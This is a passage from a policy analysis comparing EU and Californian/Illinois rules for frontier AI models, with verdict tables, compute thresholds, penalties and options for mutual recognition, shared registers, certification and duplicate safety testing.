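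The maximum penalties differ widely. The EU's limit is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so it would need to prove 101 violations to reach the same sum. California, with a limit of $1 million per violation, would need to prove 300.

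### The EU's verdict on California and Illinois

| EU duty | Binding in the state? | Supervised? | Same results? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks | Yes, for large developers | Officials see summaries, not the tests | Mostly | Accept with conditions |
| Assess manipulation and risks to rights | No | No | No | Refuse |
| Reduce risks before release | Only what the developer's framework promises | Illinois: yearly audit from 2028. California: no routine check | Depends on the framework | Accept with conditions |
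| Secure the model | Only what the developer's framework promises | Illinois: yearly audit from 2028. California: no routine check | Depends on the framework | Accept with conditions |
| Report incidents (California) | Yes | State office receives reports | Slower and narrower | Refuse |
| Report incidents (Illinois) | Yes, from 2027 | State agency and attorney general receive reports | Faster but narrower | Accept for incidents both cover, with follow-up reports |
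| Have outsiders evaluate the model (Code only) | No | No | No; Illinois audits compliance only | Refuse |
| Face penalties | Yes | Attorney general must sue | Much lower maximum | Refuse and keep EU fines |

The conditions could work as they did for American clearing houses. The EU could ask a large developer to promise in its safety framework that it will reassess a model after adding safeguards and will not release it until the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework is binding in both states. For security, the developer could adopt the Code's description of outside attackers as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

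This would save the EU less work than it did in finance, because the AI Office would have to read each framework itself.

In finance, a regime must pass all three tests. Both states fail that standard today because neither has a record of supervision. The verdicts in the table hold only if they build one.

The favourable verdicts in the table hold only for models above the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and that level, every verdict becomes a refusal, because the state imposes no duty that the EU could accept. Above 10^26, the EU can accept a state's incident reports, but for risk assessment, mitigation and security the developer must also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Using data from Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU could rely on the states for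 at most one in six of the models it regulates most heavily, though the count is incomplete and the share should rise as developers use more compute.

### The states' verdict on the EU

California and Illinois can currently accept only federal rules in place of their own, so they would need new legislation to recognise the EU's. If they had that legislation, the EU would pass the supervision test more easily than either state does, because its AI Office can test models itself, though it has had that power only since August.

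The binding test is harder for the EU AI Act to pass. The four duties in Article 55 are law, but the deadlines are in a voluntary code, and a company that misses a deadline has not necessarily broken the Act. A state could solve this by recognising only developers that follow the Code and treating a breach of it as a violation of state law, as the existing federal clauses do.

| State duty | EU counterpart | California's verdict | Illinois's verdict |
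|---|---|---|---|
| Assess catastrophic risk | The same main risks and more | Accept | Accept |
| Publish the safety framework | A summary, and only where needed to manage risk | Refuse | Refuse |
| Summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months | Report on the most capable released models, normally updated every six months | Refuse for unreleased models | Refuse for unreleased models |
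| Report incidents | 2 to 15 days | Accept, if developers also report deceptive models and imminent danger | Refuse, except for infrastructure |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Company reviews its own framework every year | No such duty | Refuse |
| Face penalties | Up to 3% of turnover | Accept | Accept |

The EU's law covers more models and more harms than the American state laws, but it would fail some of the states' tests, most clearly on publication. The American laws rely heavily on the public and the press to read companies' safety plans, while in the EU the AI Office receives the full framework and the public may get a summary.

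The threshold gap does not matter when a US state recognizes EU compliance, because every model above 10^26 FLOP is also above 10^25. The EU therefore regulates nearly all the models that the states cover, except those that a company keeps for its own research and those whose providers rebut the EU's presumption. But recognition would mostly benefit American companies, which could satisfy California's law by filing with the EU. California would then rely on a foreign authority to supervise firms in San Francisco, which would be hard to defend to its voters.

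### Accepting the evidence but not the verdict

Partial recognition could start with test results. A host would accept a foreign laboratory's evidence and decide for itself whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose an American institute finds that a model raises novices' success at a difficult laboratory procedure from 10% to 25%. Based on the same result, American officials might allow the model's release with safeguards, while the AI Office might demand tighter limits.

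This design avoids the dispute over which harms are catastrophic, and it covers models in the threshold gap if somebody has tested them. The Code already requires much of the necessary documentation. A signatory's report to the AI Office must include its test results, an account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

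A host may not be able to tell a careful test from a careless one. A low score on a weapons test could mean that the model is safe or that the testers gave up early. The host could reduce this risk by asking for full transcripts and regrading a sample. If a test has 200 tasks and the laboratory graded 30 of them wrongly, a host that regrades 20 at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one error. If only 10 are wrong, the chance is about 66%. Regrading would not reveal whether the testers tried hard enough, so the host would still have to run some tests itself.

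Secrecy is harder to fix because the Code lets a developer remove material from its report if national security law requires it. Results about weapons are the most likely to be removed.

### A shared list of covered models

Regulators could also keep a shared register listing each model's developer, its approximate compute and the laws that cover it. The EU must already publish a list of models with systemic risk, and California could add the models its law covers. Each authority would then know which models it had to supervise alone.

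A list creates no duties, so California could not supervise a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP just because the EU had listed it. The list would still stop a host from assuming that someone else was supervising the model. It would also give California's Department of Technology evidence for its annual review of the state's definitions. Developers who treat compute as a trade secret could report a range, such as 10^25 to 10^26.

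The regulators would first have to agree on what counts as one model. The EU Code treats versions with different tools or safeguards as the same model for many purposes, while Illinois requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version". Versions that count as one model under the Code might therefore need separate reports in Illinois.

### Recognising single duties

A host could accept one duty at a time, much as the CFTC does under substituted compliance. Incident reporting is the best candidate. The Code's first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response, which is nearly everything Illinois requires. A developer could therefore write one report, add a line on why the incident qualifies under state law, and send it to every regulator by the earliest deadline.

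Critics could fairly object that developers would pick the lightest version of each duty. A company might combine California's 15-day deadline with the EU's looser publication rule and end up with weaker obligations than either legislature approved. Regulators can prevent this by accepting only rules at least as strict as their own, as the state clauses broadly require of federal rules.

A regulator that compares duties one by one would miss trade-offs between them, and might refuse a regime that is just as safe overall. In the clearing-house case, for example, the EU accepted a shorter American margin period because another American rule made up for it. The problem is small for incident reports, since a fast report does not depend much on the rest of the regime. It is larger for risk assessment and mitigation, because a company that tests less thoroughly may need stronger safeguards.

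### Checking against the host's rules

Under conformity assessment, a body in the home state would check a model against the host's requirements. An American laboratory could test a model against the Code and report to the AI Office. The host's definition would determine which models to test, so the difference in thresholds would no longer matter. A Californian start-up with a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model could use the same laboratory as Google.

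The Code already comes close to this. Its outside evaluators can be based anywhere, as long as they have the right expertise, protect confidential information and are independent of the developer. Illinois has similar independence rules for auditors, so one firm might work under both.

But the developer would choose and pay the evaluator, who would want to be hired again. Illinois bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but that does not remove this incentive. Developers also often give outside evaluators limited access, which makes the tests less reliable. The host could assign evaluators from an approved list and set a minimum level of access. For most risks, the Code suggests at least 20 business days for testing and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

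The main limit may be the supply of qualified evaluators. The Code makes an exception for companies that cannot find one, which suggests that its drafters expected shortages. A government institute could do the evaluations instead, but its government might stop it from sharing the results.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed a more ambitious design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify that a state's oversight meets common standards, without certifying individual companies or models. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could restrict exports of inputs such as specialised chips. The proposal draws on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering controls.

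If six regulators each assessed the other five, they would carry out 30 assessments, while a common certification body would need six. The body would also be a shared institution, and in Verdier's account, recognition is fragile outside the EU because there is no such institution there.

The body judging equivalence would need its own definition of a frontier model. If it required oversight of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, California would fail the test until its legislature lowered its threshold. If it chose 10^26, the EU would still have to supervise the models between the two thresholds by itself.

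The largest obstacle is the United States. If it stayed out, members would have to refuse products built with American models, on which their own companies rely. Their threat to do so would be about as believable as the EU's threat to stop using London's clearing houses. Supporters can reply that certification could start with a few willing states and no trade restrictions. The Financial Action Task Force is not based on a treaty, yet its public lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering have pushed governments to change their laws. Those lists work largely because banks avoid risky countries, and it is unclear whether businesses would avoid a leading AI model for a similar reason.

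### The case for duplication

All these designs assume that regulators lose little by testing a model only once, which is doubtful while testing methods are immature. If two institutes work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability, there is an 84% chance that at least one will find it. In the institutes' first joint exercise, only a comparison with the British and American results revealed that Singapore's mathematics score was too low. A host that had accepted Singapore's result alone would have had no reason to question it.

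The benefit of a second test depends on how independent it is of the first. Two institutes that use the same questions, software and instructions will probably make the same mistakes, so the second test adds little. Shared methods make recognition easier but duplicate testing less useful.

Duplication also takes up the time of scarce specialists. The experts who chaired the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the EU's AI safety unit, which had 36 in July 2026, according to Stan. If those specialists repeat good American tests, they have less time for models that nobody else examines, including those in the threshold gap.

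Much of today's overlap, however, is paperwork. California and Illinois do not test models, so a developer that reports to them and to the EU is not getting three independent examinations. Regulators could merge those filings and lose little, as long as each still received a copy. But there is a strong argument for duplicating tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Regulators could decide in advance when to stop repeating a test, for example once two institutes working separately have reached similar scores on several models. In the mathematics exercise, the three institutes' scores came within 1.6 points of each other only after they shared their code and logs. They have not published a comparable check for agents.
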